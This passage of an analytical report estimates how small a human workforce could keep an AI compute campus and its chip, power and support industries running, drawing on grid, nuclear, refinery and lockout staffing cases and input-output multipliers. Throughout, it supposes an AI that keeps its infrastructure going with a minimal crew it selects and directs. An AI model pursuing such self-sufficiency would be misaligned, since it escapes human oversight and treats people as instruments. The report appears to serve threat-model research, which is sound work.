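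An easier option is to make older chips such as the A100, which TSMC made with lithography machines that use longer-wavelength light than EUV. These chips do 40 percent as much work per watt as newer ones, so a campus filled with them would lose 60 percent of its computing power, but it would not need EUV machines. It would still need ASML or a competitor for the older machines.

Using even older chips would simplify the industry more but take much more electricity. Chips from 2000 might need 100 times as much energy for the same calculation. TSMC had 15,880 employees that year, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*, and even then it relied on outside suppliers for its machines and materials.

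The engineer who builds AI models for a fab is much less optimistic than Byrnes about how quickly an AI could change chipmaking. Even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoid robots, the engineer guesses that the growth rate of advanced chip production would rise only from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent over the next two or three years. Assembling an EUV machine takes four or five months, and installing it in a fab brings the total to seven to nine months. Reaching a good yield on a new process has historically taken one to two years, because engineers have to run real wafers, find the defects and try again.

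Electron-beam writing would slow that trial and error. Fifteen layers at 25 days each take just over a year, not counting the other steps. Engineers could speed up early tests by writing only a few chips on each wafer, which might take a day or so per layer. But the engineer warns that many defects appear only in volume production, and those would take years to find.

The two views are compatible. The engineer's forecast covers only the next few years, while Byrnes's AI has no deadline, though it needs enough working chips to last until the new industry produces its own chips. With failures of 3 percent a year and no replacements, the reference campus would still have about 74 percent of its accelerators after ten years. At 9 percent a year, it would have about 41 percent.

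### Chip and server makers for the reference campus

The first three rows are the campus's share of a large industry that also serves other customers. The last two are for a campus that has to support the whole industry by itself.

| Case | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work, 15-year chip life | 200 | 600 |
| Share of the work, 6-year chip life | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of the work, 3-year chip life | 1,000 | 3,000 |
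| Smallest complete chain, with EUV | 37,000 | 160,000 |
| Smallest complete chain, with electron-beam writers | 28,000 | 124,000 |

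## How small a crew has kept plants and control rooms running in emergencies?

The estimates of lean crews so far come mostly from adding up tasks. Some real control rooms and plants have run with unusual or reduced crews because of a pandemic, several labor disputes and a war. The largest measured staffing cut that still kept customers supplied was about 40 percent, and it lasted less than four weeks.

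### Eight weeks in trailers

New York's grid operator, NYISO, moved 37 volunteers into its two control centers on March 23, 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the state. They lived there for eight weeks, cut off from outside contact, an arrangement called *sequestration*. The group consisted of 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two cooks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026).

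NYISO, New York's grid operator, split its operators between two control rooms about 15 miles apart. One group worked days at the first and the other worked nights at the second, so the two never met. Seven operators worked each 12-hour shift, and a maintenance worker disinfected the control room afterward. The staff slept in camping trailers, according to NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020). About half the operators had served in the Navy and were used to long absences from home.

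In 2026, two of the operators looked back on the stay. One said the hardest part was leaving his family without knowing for how long. Supplies were short at first, and the crew at one site lived on frozen pot pies and macaroni and cheese for a few days. Families could visit on Thursdays but had to stay outside the gates. Neither man mentioned exhaustion or mistakes, though NYISO published the account on its own website and might have left those out.

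The operators plausibly suffered little exhaustion, because keeping seven of them on duty around the clock takes 1,176 hours of work a week, or about 38 hours for each of the 31. NYISO had isolated a full roster, but 14 people working 12 hours every day could have covered the same positions for a while. The episode is good evidence that a normal crew can live at work for two months, but it is little evidence of how small a crew can be.

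Only four people cooked, cleaned and looked after the buildings for the other 33, which was possible because suppliers kept delivering. Two utilities, Con Edison and National Grid, were also ready to take over NYISO's reliability work if too many of its operators fell ill, and they practiced for this every year, according to POWER's *NYISO Workers Now Living at Grid Control Centers*.

Demand was unusually low that spring, with a daily peak of around 15,000 megawatts. This made some days easier, but low demand can push the grid's voltage too high, so the operators had to spend more time keeping it down.

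### PJM postpones its maintenance

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, isolated its operators for a month starting in April 2020. It had already lengthened their shifts from 8 to 12 hours. It also turned a training simulator into a third control room and staffed all three around the clock, as PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu described in IEEE-USA InSight.

PJM trained former operators and recent retirees as a reserve. Bernabeu cautioned that experienced operators have "tribal knowledge" that training can't easily pass on.

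Much of the relief came from postponing work. Power companies do much of their maintenance in spring, but in 2020 they took about 37 percent fewer plants and lines out of service for it. Daily peak demand fell by about 10 percent, which left the grid more spare capacity if something broke. Bernabeu wrote that the companies couldn't postpone maintenance indefinitely, and PJM prepared for a rush of it in the fall.

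The plants also relied on stockpiled supplies. PJM's *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* (2021) lists measures that plants in the region reported. Some had stocked enough chemicals and other supplies to last four to six weeks, and some admitted contractors only for emergency repairs. But about a third of PJM's generation depended on pipeline gas, so PJM stayed in constant contact with the gas industry, whose crews were still working.

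### How many absences EDF planned for

The French utility EDF had 57 reactors in 2020, with a capacity of 62.3 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF, Orano prepare for COVID-19 impact* (2020). On March 16 it activated a plan for running them with 40 percent of the staff absent for two to three weeks, or 25 percent absent for 12 weeks. EDF had used the same plan during the 2003 SARS outbreak and the 2009 swine flu pandemic, according to NucNet's *Special teams can be mobilised if needed, says Paris-based nuclear society SFEN*.

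The plants reach their limit after losing three weeks of work per employee when 25 percent of staff are absent for 12 weeks, but after losing only about one week per employee when 40 percent are absent. So a growing backlog can't be the whole problem. At 40 percent, there are probably too few people left for some of the jobs that can't wait.

These are planning figures and don't measure how many people stayed home. Utility Week reported that absences reached 10 percent at EDF's British nuclear plants. If the French limits apply to a nuclear plant for the reference campus, its permanent workforce could fall from 400 to 300 for three months, or to 240 for two to three weeks.

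Refueling and major maintenance suffered even without such deep cuts. EDF said the health crisis had disrupted work planned for its maintenance outages and reduced how much power its reactors could produce. The company expected that electricity use might fall by as much as 20 percent, making the loss easier to absorb. It also considered taking some reactors offline to help secure the winter's supply.

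The US utility industry group EEI considered a harsher case, asking what a company would have to do to survive nine months with 40 percent fewer workers and no outside help, according to Vasquez (2020), in *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst*. This was a worst case for planning, and no utility had to operate under those conditions.

A much smaller loss of staff briefly shut down one US power plant. A control room operator tested positive for the virus, two colleagues went into isolation, and the plant stayed shut while cleaners disinfected the control area. A large staff elsewhere in the plant could not solve the problem, because a critical room was contaminated.

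### Con Edison without its union workers

On July 1, 2012, Con Edison, which supplies electricity to New York City and nearby Westchester County, locked out its union workers after contract talks broke down. *Profiles of significant collective bargaining disputes of 2012* (Ashack, 2013) lists 8,000 workers locked out. *The Consolidated Edison Lockout* (Parrott, 2012), testimony by an economist who opposed the lockout, gives 8,500. About 5,000 managers, retirees, recent hires and contractors replaced them.

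Con Edison executive John Miksad told state legislators that 1,000 of the replacements were supervisors who had come up through the ranks and had the same training as the union workers. Nearly 700 were contractors. The company offered three-day refresher courses for jobs such as splicing cables, according to *Con Edison Says Operations Are Running Safely* (Bussanich, 2012).

By Miksad's figures, the replacements repaired faults faster than the regular crews had in the same part of July in earlier years.

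| Average time to restore service | 2010 | 2011 | 2012, during the lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power outages | 3.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Failed feeder cables | 20.2 hours | 19.2 hours | 14.5 hours |

Miksad was defending the lockout, and the averages don't show whether the faults were equally serious each year. But the averages are believable, because the company had sent most of its managers into the field and put repairs ahead of nearly everything else.

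It had also not reduced the hours worked by much, and may have increased them, even though the number of people fell by about 40 percent. Parrott reports that the replacements worked 12-hour shifts six days a week, which comes to 360,000 hours a week if all 5,000 did so. The 8,000 to 8,500 people they replaced would have worked 320,000 to 340,000 hours at 40 hours each. These totals are rough, because some of the regular workers would have done overtime in July and some replacements probably worked less than 72 hours.

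Con Edison still had to drop a lot of work. It suspended construction on its transmission lines and substations and some gas leak surveys and repairs, and it stopped reading most meters. Only one of the usual 10 to 14 vehicles was scanning the streets for stray voltage, which can electrocute people who touch a lamp post or manhole cover, so a full scan would take about a year instead of the normal month. In its petition to regulators, the union said the company was also cutting back inspections of transformers and manholes, according to PULP Network (2012).

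The Nation's *'When We Go Out, the Lights Go Out'* reports that two managers were injured in the first four days, one with severe burns to the face. At the usual US utility rate of roughly three injuries per 100 workers a year, a workforce of 5,000 would have one or two injuries in four days anyway, so these two are weak evidence that the replacements were less safe. A severe burn is, however, worse than a typical recorded injury.

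During a heat wave, Con Edison lowered the voltage by 5 percent in parts of Manhattan while workers repaired equipment. It denied that the reduction was related to the dispute, according to Utility Dive's *Con Ed enacts New York brownout due to heat wave amid lockout*. A manager at the company told a reporter, "As long as nothing major happens, we can maintain the system." The lockout ended on July 26, when the governor brokered a deal because severe storms were on the way.

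### Refineries run by managers

Oil refineries, like power plants, run day and night with operators monitoring them from control rooms, and mistakes can cause fires and explosions. In the 2015 US refinery strike, more than 6,000 workers walked out at 15 plants, 12 of them refineries. The national dispute lasted about six weeks, and some local disputes lasted longer. Managers and other replacements kept all but one of the refineries running. Tesoro fully shut down its refinery in Martinez, California, which was already partly shut for maintenance when the strike began.

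ExxonMobil's refinery in Beaumont, Texas, ran for much longer without its union workers. The company locked out about 650 people on May 1, 2021. Their union, the USW, said its count of more than 650 also included workers at a blending and packaging plant. The refinery normally produces about 369,000 barrels a day, according to NOLN's *Exxon Offers Proposal to Locked-Out Refinery Workers* (2021).

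Managers and temporary workers ran the refinery until the union accepted a contract ten months later, as Inspectioneering's *Texas Oil Refinery Workers Ratify Exxon Labor Contract Offer* (2022) reported. That is more than ten times as long as the Con Edison lockout. But the company and the union gave figures only for the locked-out workers, not their replacements, so as many people may have been running the refinery as before.

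Exxon had trained its temporary crew in advance, according to Bloomberg News' *Exxon Seeks to Keep Refinery Running in Lockout as Summer Nears* (2021). By the time of the settlement, a fifth of the locked-out workers had left the company. Their replacements had worked at the site as contractors throughout the ten-month lockout, according to Inspectioneering's *ExxonMobil's Lockout of Texas Refinery Workers Ruled Legal* (2024). The Beaumont lockout is therefore better evidence that a company can replace its workers than that it can run a refinery with fewer people.

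Exxon later told the US labor board it had feared that a strike might force the refinery to shut down and restart units, which carried a high risk (Hart Energy's *Exxon Tells US Labor Board Refinery Lockout Did Not Target Union*). Tesoro's decision at Martinez fits this concern. A replacement crew seems much better at keeping a plant running steadily than at restarting it. The chillers at an AI campus are a similar weak point.

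### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, Europe's largest, in March 2022. The plant had about 11,500 staff before the war and 4,500 in early 2024, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures in the Stimson Center's *The Enduring Risk of Human Error at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. By mid-2024 it had about 5,000, with 800 positions still open, the IAEA reported. The plant therefore had 57 to 61 percent fewer staff in 2024 than before the war, a far deeper and longer cut than the one at Con Edison.

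But the plant generates no power. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, which means that the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below its boiling point. Pumps still have to cool the nuclear fuel, but after years of shutdown it gives off little heat. When the plant lost both its power lines, its generators had enough diesel for another ten days. After that, the nuclear fuel would have taken several more weeks to become damaged, according to *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), a note by the Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS. In a running reactor that lost all cooling, the fuel would be damaged within hours.

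The plant also started with an unusually large staff. Before the war, it had about 2,000 people for each of its 5.7 gigawatts of capacity, five times the US rate. Even 5,000 people is nearly 900 per gigawatt, about twice the rate in US nuclear generation, even though US reactors are running. The plant's Russian management told the IAEA that Russian plants normally have far fewer staff than Ukrainian ones. Some of the jobs cut may therefore have been ones that other countries give to contractors or manage without.

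In spring 2025, about 2,100 people came to work at the site on an average working day and 300 on weekends and holidays (IAEA, 2025). At least six out of seven weekday workers therefore do jobs that can wait for two days. The weekend staff is about 50 people per reactor, probably not counting the soldiers who occupy the site.

Whether the plant has enough qualified operators is in dispute. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that it was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown." The Ukrainian Nuclear Society, a professional group, said there was a catastrophic shortage. It said the number of licensed specialists had dropped from 159 to 22, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian industry group challenges Grossi's assessment of staffing crisis*.

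The figure of 22 probably leaves out operators with Russian authorization. The IAEA (2025) later reported that its staff saw at least three authorized people in each of the six control rooms in summer 2025, or 18 at a time. Filling 18 positions around the clock takes at least 36 people. This supports Grossi on the numbers but doesn't show how well the newer operators know the plant, and security personnel sometimes prevented the inspectors from talking openly with staff.

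The equipment is in worse condition than one would expect from the staffing figures. The inspectors saw early signs of corrosion in several reactor halls, where moisture condenses because the reactors are cold. About 600 people were maintaining the safety systems in spring 2025, yet the IAEA found that maintenance was less thorough than at a normally operating plant. Yearly servicing of the emergency diesel generators was late because spare parts were slow to arrive.

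In November 2026 the plant had to rely on those generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair the power line. So even a plant that generates no electricity has needed line workers, diesel deliveries and parts from outside. It has also borrowed 100 to 150 people from Russian nuclear plants to fill vacancies.

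### How far the crews fell

| Case | Usual staff | Reduced staff | Cut | Duration | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYISO, 2020 | 31 operators on a normal workload | 31 | None | 8 weeks | Normal, with low demand |
| PJM, 2020 | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown | 1 month | Normal, with low demand |
| EDF's plan, mild case | 100% | 75% | 25% | 12 weeks | Planned, not tested |
| EDF's plan, severe case | 100% | 60% | 40% | 2–3 weeks | Planned, not tested |
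| Con Edison, 2012 | 8,000–8,500 | 5,000 | 38–41% | 26 days | Power on, other work suspended |
| Refinery strike, 2015 | Over 6,000 strikers | Not reported | Unknown | 6 weeks or more | Nearly all refineries running |
| Beaumont, 2021–22 | About 650 | Not reported | Unknown | 10 months | Refinery running |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | 11,500 | 4,500–5,000 in 2024 | 57–61% | Over 4 years | No power generated |

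Con Edison is the only example with both a measured staffing cut and customers to supply. Its cut was almost the same size as in EDF's severe case. It seems reasonable to assume that a normally staffed utility or plant can run without 40 percent of its people for two to four weeks, and without 25 percent for about three months.

The lean crews for the reference campus have less slack than that. By the shift arithmetic, 24 to 30 people could fill the data center's round-the-clock positions for a short time, at least 80 percent fewer than the lean crew of 150. That cut would be twice as deep as Con Edison's. It may be possible, because none of these companies was trying to find the smallest crew that would work. But none of them cut that far, and doing so would leave nobody to cover for an operator who fell ill.

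### Why a crew for weeks is too small for years

If 5,000 people can run Con Edison's system for 26 days, the minimum for 26 days is 5,000 or fewer. Running it for several years would take at least 5,000 people, and probably many more.

The crews depended on experienced people and were not training new ones. Con Edison's supervisors could splice cables because that had once been their job, and PJM's reserve consisted largely of people who had already worked in the control room. Such a reserve shrinks if no new workers gain that experience. At the 8 percent yearly turnover of US plant operators and dispatchers, a crew that hires nobody loses a third of its members in five years.

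Postponed work also piles up. If power companies skipped 37 percent of their scheduled maintenance every season, as they did around PJM in spring 2020, they would be a year's worth of maintenance behind in less than three years. By then some of the postponed jobs would have led to breakdowns, which usually take more labor to fix than the maintenance would have taken. A crew already working 72 hours a week has few hours left to catch up.

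Each of these cuts also affected one company or industry while the rest of society carried on. Beaumont still received crude oil, and Con Edison could buy cable and hire contractors from other states. During the pandemic many people stayed home, but farms, gas fields and chemical plants kept working. An AI that tried to run on a small workforce would be cutting its suppliers' crews at the same time as its own.

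Con Edison was also lucky with its timing. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of its system and knocked down its lines in late October 2012, three months after the regular workers came back, and the company needed them and thousands more from other utilities. A replacement crew on 12-hour shifts would have had no reserves of its own for the storm, and a crew that has to last for years will eventually face a similar one.

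## How many more people does this workforce depend on?

Each core worker probably depends on the work of about one other person, who might grow food, treat the sick, teach children or make household goods. The *support multiplier*, total workers divided by core workers, is then about 2. It could be as low as 1.2 if farming is mechanized and people have only the bare necessities, or about 5 if they live more comfortably. Published job multipliers for data centers, which measure something different, range from 1.7 to 5.5.

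### Following the purchases

Economists usually count indirect workers with input–output analysis, which uses a table of what each industry buys from the others. Total labor is l(I − A)⁻¹y, where l is the number of workers per unit of output, A is the purchases each industry makes per unit of output, and y is final demand, the output that goes to users outside the system. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

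Take an economy with only two industries:

| To make $1 of | Electricity used | Equipment used | Workers per $1 million of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.20 | 1 |
| Equipment | $0.20 | $0.40 | 4 |

Suppose a data center buys $100 million of electricity, which takes 100 workers to generate. The power plants use up $10 million of electricity and $20 million of equipment. Making those takes $5 million of electricity and $10 million of equipment, and each further round is half the size of the last. All the rounds add up to $120 million of electricity and $40 million of equipment, and the term (I − A)⁻¹ gives this endless sum in one step. With 1 worker per $1 million of electricity and 4 per $1 million of equipment, the total is 120 × 1 + 40 × 4 = 280 workers. The 100 direct workers therefore depend on 180 indirect ones, and the multiplier is 2.8.

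Workers also spend their wages, which supports "induced" jobs in shops, clinics and restaurants. Type I multipliers leave these jobs out and Type II multipliers include them, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Two counts of Virginia's data centers

JLARC commissioned a model of Virginia's data centers for its audit. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) covers the whole country and each state. The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, paid for it. Both studies include induced jobs.

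| Study and activity | Direct jobs | Total jobs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLARC, Virginia, construction | 35,110 | 59,047 | 1.7 |
| JLARC, Virginia, operations | 4,373 | 14,817 | 3.4 |
| PwC, Virginia, operations | 49,000 | 127,800 | 2.6 |
| PwC, United States, operations | 1,005,080 | 3,783,980 | 3.8 |
| PwC, United States, with capital spending | 1,005,080 | 5,495,100 | 5.5 |

PwC's highest figure includes jobs in building and equipping new data centers, but PwC counts none of them as direct jobs. Its multiplier for operations is also higher for the country than for Virginia, partly because a state model leaves out suppliers in other states.

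The studies also use different definitions of a data center job. PwC finds 11 times as many direct jobs in Virginia as JLARC does. PwC counts everyone in the standard industry category for data processing and web hosting, plus some workers in related IT services. JLARC found that only 15 percent of Virginia's jobs in that category were data center jobs in 2016. PwC has also widened its definition. Its *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) gave 603,900 direct jobs for 2023, and the 2026 edition gives 1,004,780 for the same year.

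JLARC's definition is also narrow because it counts full-time contractors, about half the people on site, as indirect workers. Counting them as direct would double the direct jobs to about 8,700 and halve the multiplier to 1.7.

The multiplier also depends on assumptions about how data centers spend their money. In the standard model, they spent less than 1 percent of their revenue on electricity. JLARC's modelers raised the share to 40 percent, which lowered the multiplier for operations by about 20 percent.

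None of these models shows that the supported jobs are new or nearby. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports that rural economies gain hardly any jobs.

### Average spending is a poor guide to need

A high multiplier can simply mean that an industry has few direct workers. In *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries*, a table by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, $1 million of demand for oil and gas supports 0.72 direct jobs and 3.89 others, a multiplier of 6.4. Growing crops has a multiplier of only 2.3 because it takes nearly ten times as many direct workers per dollar.

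Automation therefore raises the multiplier even if the site needs no more outside support than before. If a site with 1,000 workers and 2,000 outside supporters cuts its own staff to 150 and still needs all 2,000 supporters, its multiplier rises from 3 to more than 14. Applying a published multiplier to a small crew at an automated site could badly underestimate the number of outside workers it depends on.

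It would also count many people twice, because the core workforce already includes the gas crews, power plant workers and equipment makers who supply the data center. Only the induced jobs, which come from workers' household spending, are mostly new. In JLARC's model, 10,988 direct and indirect workers support 3,830 induced jobs, or 0.35 per worker. The Economic Policy Institute's figures give 0.34 for oil and gas, 0.39 for coal and 0.32 for crops. Adding only the induced jobs to the core workforce gives a multiplier of about 1.35.

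That figure includes many jobs that a bare workforce could do without. PwC's model uses average spending patterns, so its induced jobs include some in restaurants and entertainment. PwC finds that services account for by far the largest share of the jobs that data centers support elsewhere.

But the figure also leaves out essential workers. Induced effects are calculated only from the income left after taxes and savings, according to IMPLAN, the software company whose model both studies use. So they miss most of the teachers, road crews and other workers paid from taxes. They also miss the foreign workers who make imported goods. If a technician buys a shirt from Bangladesh, the model counts part of a shop assistant's job but none of the jobs of the people who sewed it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Benchmark Update of the Regional Input-Output Modeling System* (2019) notes that a growing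 share of imports was pushing multipliers down, although the country still depended on the foreign workers.

### Food, medicine and the other basics

Another way to estimate support is to start with what people need. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many Americans would have to keep going to work during the first three months of an extremely deadly pandemic. The low estimate is about 14 million workers for 333 million people, and the high estimate is 45 million. The low estimate assumes that restaurants and shops close, food is delivered to homes and only a fifth of health care workers keep working.

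The Economic Policy Institute's *Essential workers by industry, 2019* uses a much broader definition and counts 55.2 million workers. The table converts the low estimate and this count into workers per 1,000 people. It also adds rough figures for schools and for replacing worn-out goods, because a population can do without both for three months but not for decades.

| Need | Bare minimum | Broad definition |
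|---|---|---|
| Food | 17 | 34 |
| Health and emergency services | 11 | 56 |
| Energy, water and communications | 7 | 14 |
| Transport and delivery | 2 | 12 |
| Upkeep of buildings and other facilities | 2 | 20 |
| Chemicals and critical manufacturing | 1 | 7 |
| Policing, government and finance | 2 | 23 |
| Schools | 6 | 20 |
| New housing, clothing, medicines and tools | 20 | 80 |
| Total per 1,000 people | 68 | 266 |

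The six school workers are teachers with classes of about 25. The last row before the total is the least certain, because it covers imported goods and farm machinery. One or two workers on a mechanized farm can feed hundreds of people, but only if other people make the tractors, fuel and fertilizer.

### Children and the old

The support workforce also has to feed and look after people who don't work. If people spend 20 years growing up, 40 working and 20 retired, a stable population has two people for every worker. Working for 50 years instead of 40 would lower that to 1.6. The actual US figure is about 2.1.

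With two people per worker, 1,000 workers and their dependents need 136 support workers at the bare minimum and 532 under the broad definition. Those support workers need support too, and so on, as in the two-industry example. If each worker's household needs a fraction k of one worker's labor, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − k). With the table's figures, the multipliers are 1.2 and 2.1.

Brookings' *How to protect essential workers during COVID-19* provides a rough check. It found that essential industries employed 34 to 43 percent of the US workforce. If those workers could support everyone, the multiplier would be 1.5 to 1.8. Again, this leaves out foreign workers who make imported goods.

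An AI that needed a crew for only ten years could choose adults without dependents and do without schools. A workforce that has to last indefinitely needs people to raise and teach the next generation.

### How many hours a week does a decent life take?

*The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2025) did count the labor in imports. The paper used input–output tables for many countries to calculate how much paid labor different standards of living in Britain require. It spread the hours over the working-age population, assuming that people work for 80 percent of their working-age years. The totals also cover goods and services for children and retired people.

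| Standard of living | Hours per worker per week | Multiplier with a 40-hour week | Multiplier with a 60-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare needs | 18 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| "Good life" | 46 | Impossible | 4.3 |
| British consumption in 2012 | 65 | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that supporting the population would take more labor than its workers could supply, so nobody would be left to run an AI. Britain could live this way because it imported much of the labor. The share was 59 percent in an earlier version of the study by McElroy and O'Neill (2024).

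The bare-needs scenario is too harsh to last because it leaves out beds, government, police, childcare and the replacement of worn-out buildings and machines. In the earlier version, adding government, public safety, universities, childcare, insurance and capital investment raised the working week from 26 to 48 hours. Raising the newer estimate of 18 hours by the same proportion gives about 32 hours, or a multiplier of 5 if people work 40 hours a week.

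But these figures are based on today's supply chains, which include many small farms with little machinery. In the earlier version, farming made up about 45 percent of the labor for bare needs, which would be about 8 of the 18 hours if that share still holds. The whole US food sector, including processing and shops, employs about 7 percent of workers, equivalent to about 3 hours of a 40-hour week. Mechanized farming would therefore save at least 5 hours and lower the bare-needs multiplier from 1.8 to about 1.5.

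### A settlement of 110 people

Small groups need more support per person because they can't share specialists and machines as widely. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) models this for a Mars colony cut off from Earth. It compares the hours settlers have available with the hours they need for food, air, energy, industry, building and social life. Each activity has a "sharing factor" of n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α describes how easily they can share the work. With α = 0.5, 100 people need a tenth as much labor per person as someone living alone.

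Salotti concluded that a colony needs at least 110 people to survive. That figure depends on guesses about how long each activity takes, and a colony of 110 would have no time for anything beyond survival. If every task had a sharing factor with α = 0.5, the colony would need 440 people to free half their working time, which gives a multiplier of 2. The real multiplier would probably be higher because care is harder to share than machinery.

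In the colony of 110, half the work is social, including raising children, health care, cooking and cleaning. Families on Earth do much of this without pay, so McElroy and O'Neill's hours don't include it. An AI that put every adult to work for 60 hours a week would need other people to do this unpaid work.

### Antarctic stations and oil platforms

Far fewer support workers have to live on site if the outside world supplies the rest. A typical oil platform with 100 people aboard might have 8 to 12 cooks and cleaners and one medic. The US station at the South Pole houses a little over 40 people through the winter, when planes normally can't land for about eight months. Two might be medical staff and another two or three cooks. If everyone else counts as core staff, including the mechanics who run the generators, the multiplier is 1.10 to 1.15 in both places. When New York's grid operators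 lived at work in 2020, four people looked after the other 33, which is almost the same ratio.

These communities have no farms, schools or old people. Platform workers go home every few weeks, so each job takes at least two people. Antarctic programs screen out applicants with serious health problems and bring in food, fuel and spare parts during the summer.

A small crew could replace some of this support with stockpiles. At 0.7 kilograms of dry food per person per day, the data center's lean crew of 150 would eat about 380 tons in ten years, or roughly 20 truckloads. Medicines are harder to store for that long, and the crew would still need a surgeon.

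### A multiplier for the core workforce

The low multiplier assumes mechanized farming and only basic needs. The middle one is close to the estimate based on the broad definition of essential workers. The high one allows for government, childcare, and replacing buildings and machines through today's supply chains.

| Case | Support multiplier | Support workers per core worker | Total people per core worker, with dependents |
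|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The low multiplier is realistic only for a workforce that can draw on a large economy. An isolated group of a few thousand people would need its own doctors, teachers and toolmakers, and it could not run a tractor factory or a drug plant efficiently. Even the middle figure may be too low for such a group.

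## How long does it take to train replacements, and can AI instruction shorten it?

Most of the skilled jobs behind the reference campus take one to five years to learn. AI instruction could probably reduce that to days or weeks for work that follows a fixed procedure, and perhaps halve it for trades that depend on manual skill. It would help least where workers have never recorded what makes their work succeed.

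### Years in training

Candidates for a US reactor operator's license typically need about 18 months of power plant experience before they start a training course at the site, which usually takes another 18 to 24 months, according to the NRC. The license is valid only at that plant. NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results* gives a recent pass rate of around 90 percent, but this excludes people who drop out before the exam. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, ten people from a class of 20 took the senior operator exam in 2011, nearly two years after the class started (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort*).

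A better course can shorten training even without AI. Duke Energy redesigned its operator training and cut it from 15–24 months to 12, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*.

Grid operators in Texas train for 12 to 14 months. They study for a certification exam, practise on a simulator and shadow working operators (ERCOT's *System Operator Development Program*). Greentech Media reported that operators in New York need months of software training and must stay calm under stress, and that many have run reactors on nuclear submarines or worked in air traffic control.

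Line workers need three or four years before they can do most tasks unsupervised. Facility engineers at data centers often come from the electrical and cooling trades, where an apprenticeship takes four to five years, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. For fab equipment engineers, the closest figures are for other engineers at TSMC. The company trained its first American process engineers for 12 to 18 months. A 2026 TSMC job posting, *Product Engineer (Yield & Quality)*, calls for a master's degree and six to nine months in Taiwan.

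The turnover column shows yearly job openings divided by the number of jobs, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, CSIS and O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*.

| Job | Training time | Yearly openings as a share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | 1–2 years, after about 18 months of experience | 8% |
| Grid operator | 12–14 months, then years to full competence | 9% |
| Line worker | 3–4 years | 8% |
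| Electrician or cooling mechanic | 4–5 years | About 10% for electricians |
| Fab engineer | 6–18 months, after a degree | Not reported |

These openings include jobs left by people who change occupation and a few new jobs in the growing trades. Retirement alone would create fewer openings, although CSIS estimates that a fifth to a quarter of construction workers are 55 or older, and many leave in their late fifties. At data centers, junior and mid-level operations staff have the highest turnover, according to the Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025).

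### Keeping 500 specialists

The science fiction writer Charles Stross calculated in a 2010 essay, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that a niche that needs 500 specialists has to train 20 new ones every year, plus future trainers. This assumes that each specialist works for 25 years. At the 8 percent turnover common in US power jobs, the average stay is 12.5 years, and the niche needs 40 recruits a year.

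The table adds the people in training, on the assumption that training takes four years, 80 percent of trainees finish, the others leave halfway through on average, and one trainer can teach five people.

| | 25-year careers | 8% turnover |
|---|---|---|
| New specialists needed per year | 20 | 40 |
| Trainees starting per year | 25 | 50 |
| People in training at any time | 90 | 180 |
| Trainers | 18 | 36 |
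| Total in addition to the 500 | 108 | 216 |

Training therefore adds roughly 20 to 40 percent to a workforce of such specialists. The net addition is smaller because apprentices do useful work while they learn. If half the trainees dropped out, as at Vogtle, the pool would need 40 starters a year even with 25-year careers.

A pool of 500 loses people at a fairly steady rate, but a small team can lose most of its members before replacements are trained. An isolated campus might have only five relay specialists. At 8 percent turnover, there is a 14 percent chance that at least three of them will leave within four years, before a trainee who starts today is ready. With 25-year careers, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Both figures assume that people leave independently, but an accident or a quarrel could cause several to leave at once. A small campus would have to train more people than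 it needs, or train each person in several trades.

### Learning chipmaking in Tainan

Some of what these people learn is *tacit knowledge*, skill they acquire through practice that nobody has fully written down. TSMC's first plant in Arizona is a large test of how well such knowledge transfers. Starting in April 2021, the company sent hundreds of American recruits to train at a working fab in Tainan, Taiwan (AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022)). It also moved hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families to Arizona, Rest of World reported.

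In July 2023 TSMC delayed mass production at its Arizona plant to 2025 and blamed a shortage of skilled workers, according to Fortune (2023). By October 2024, however, the share of usable chips in the plant's early production was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to the head of TSMC's US division (Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024)).

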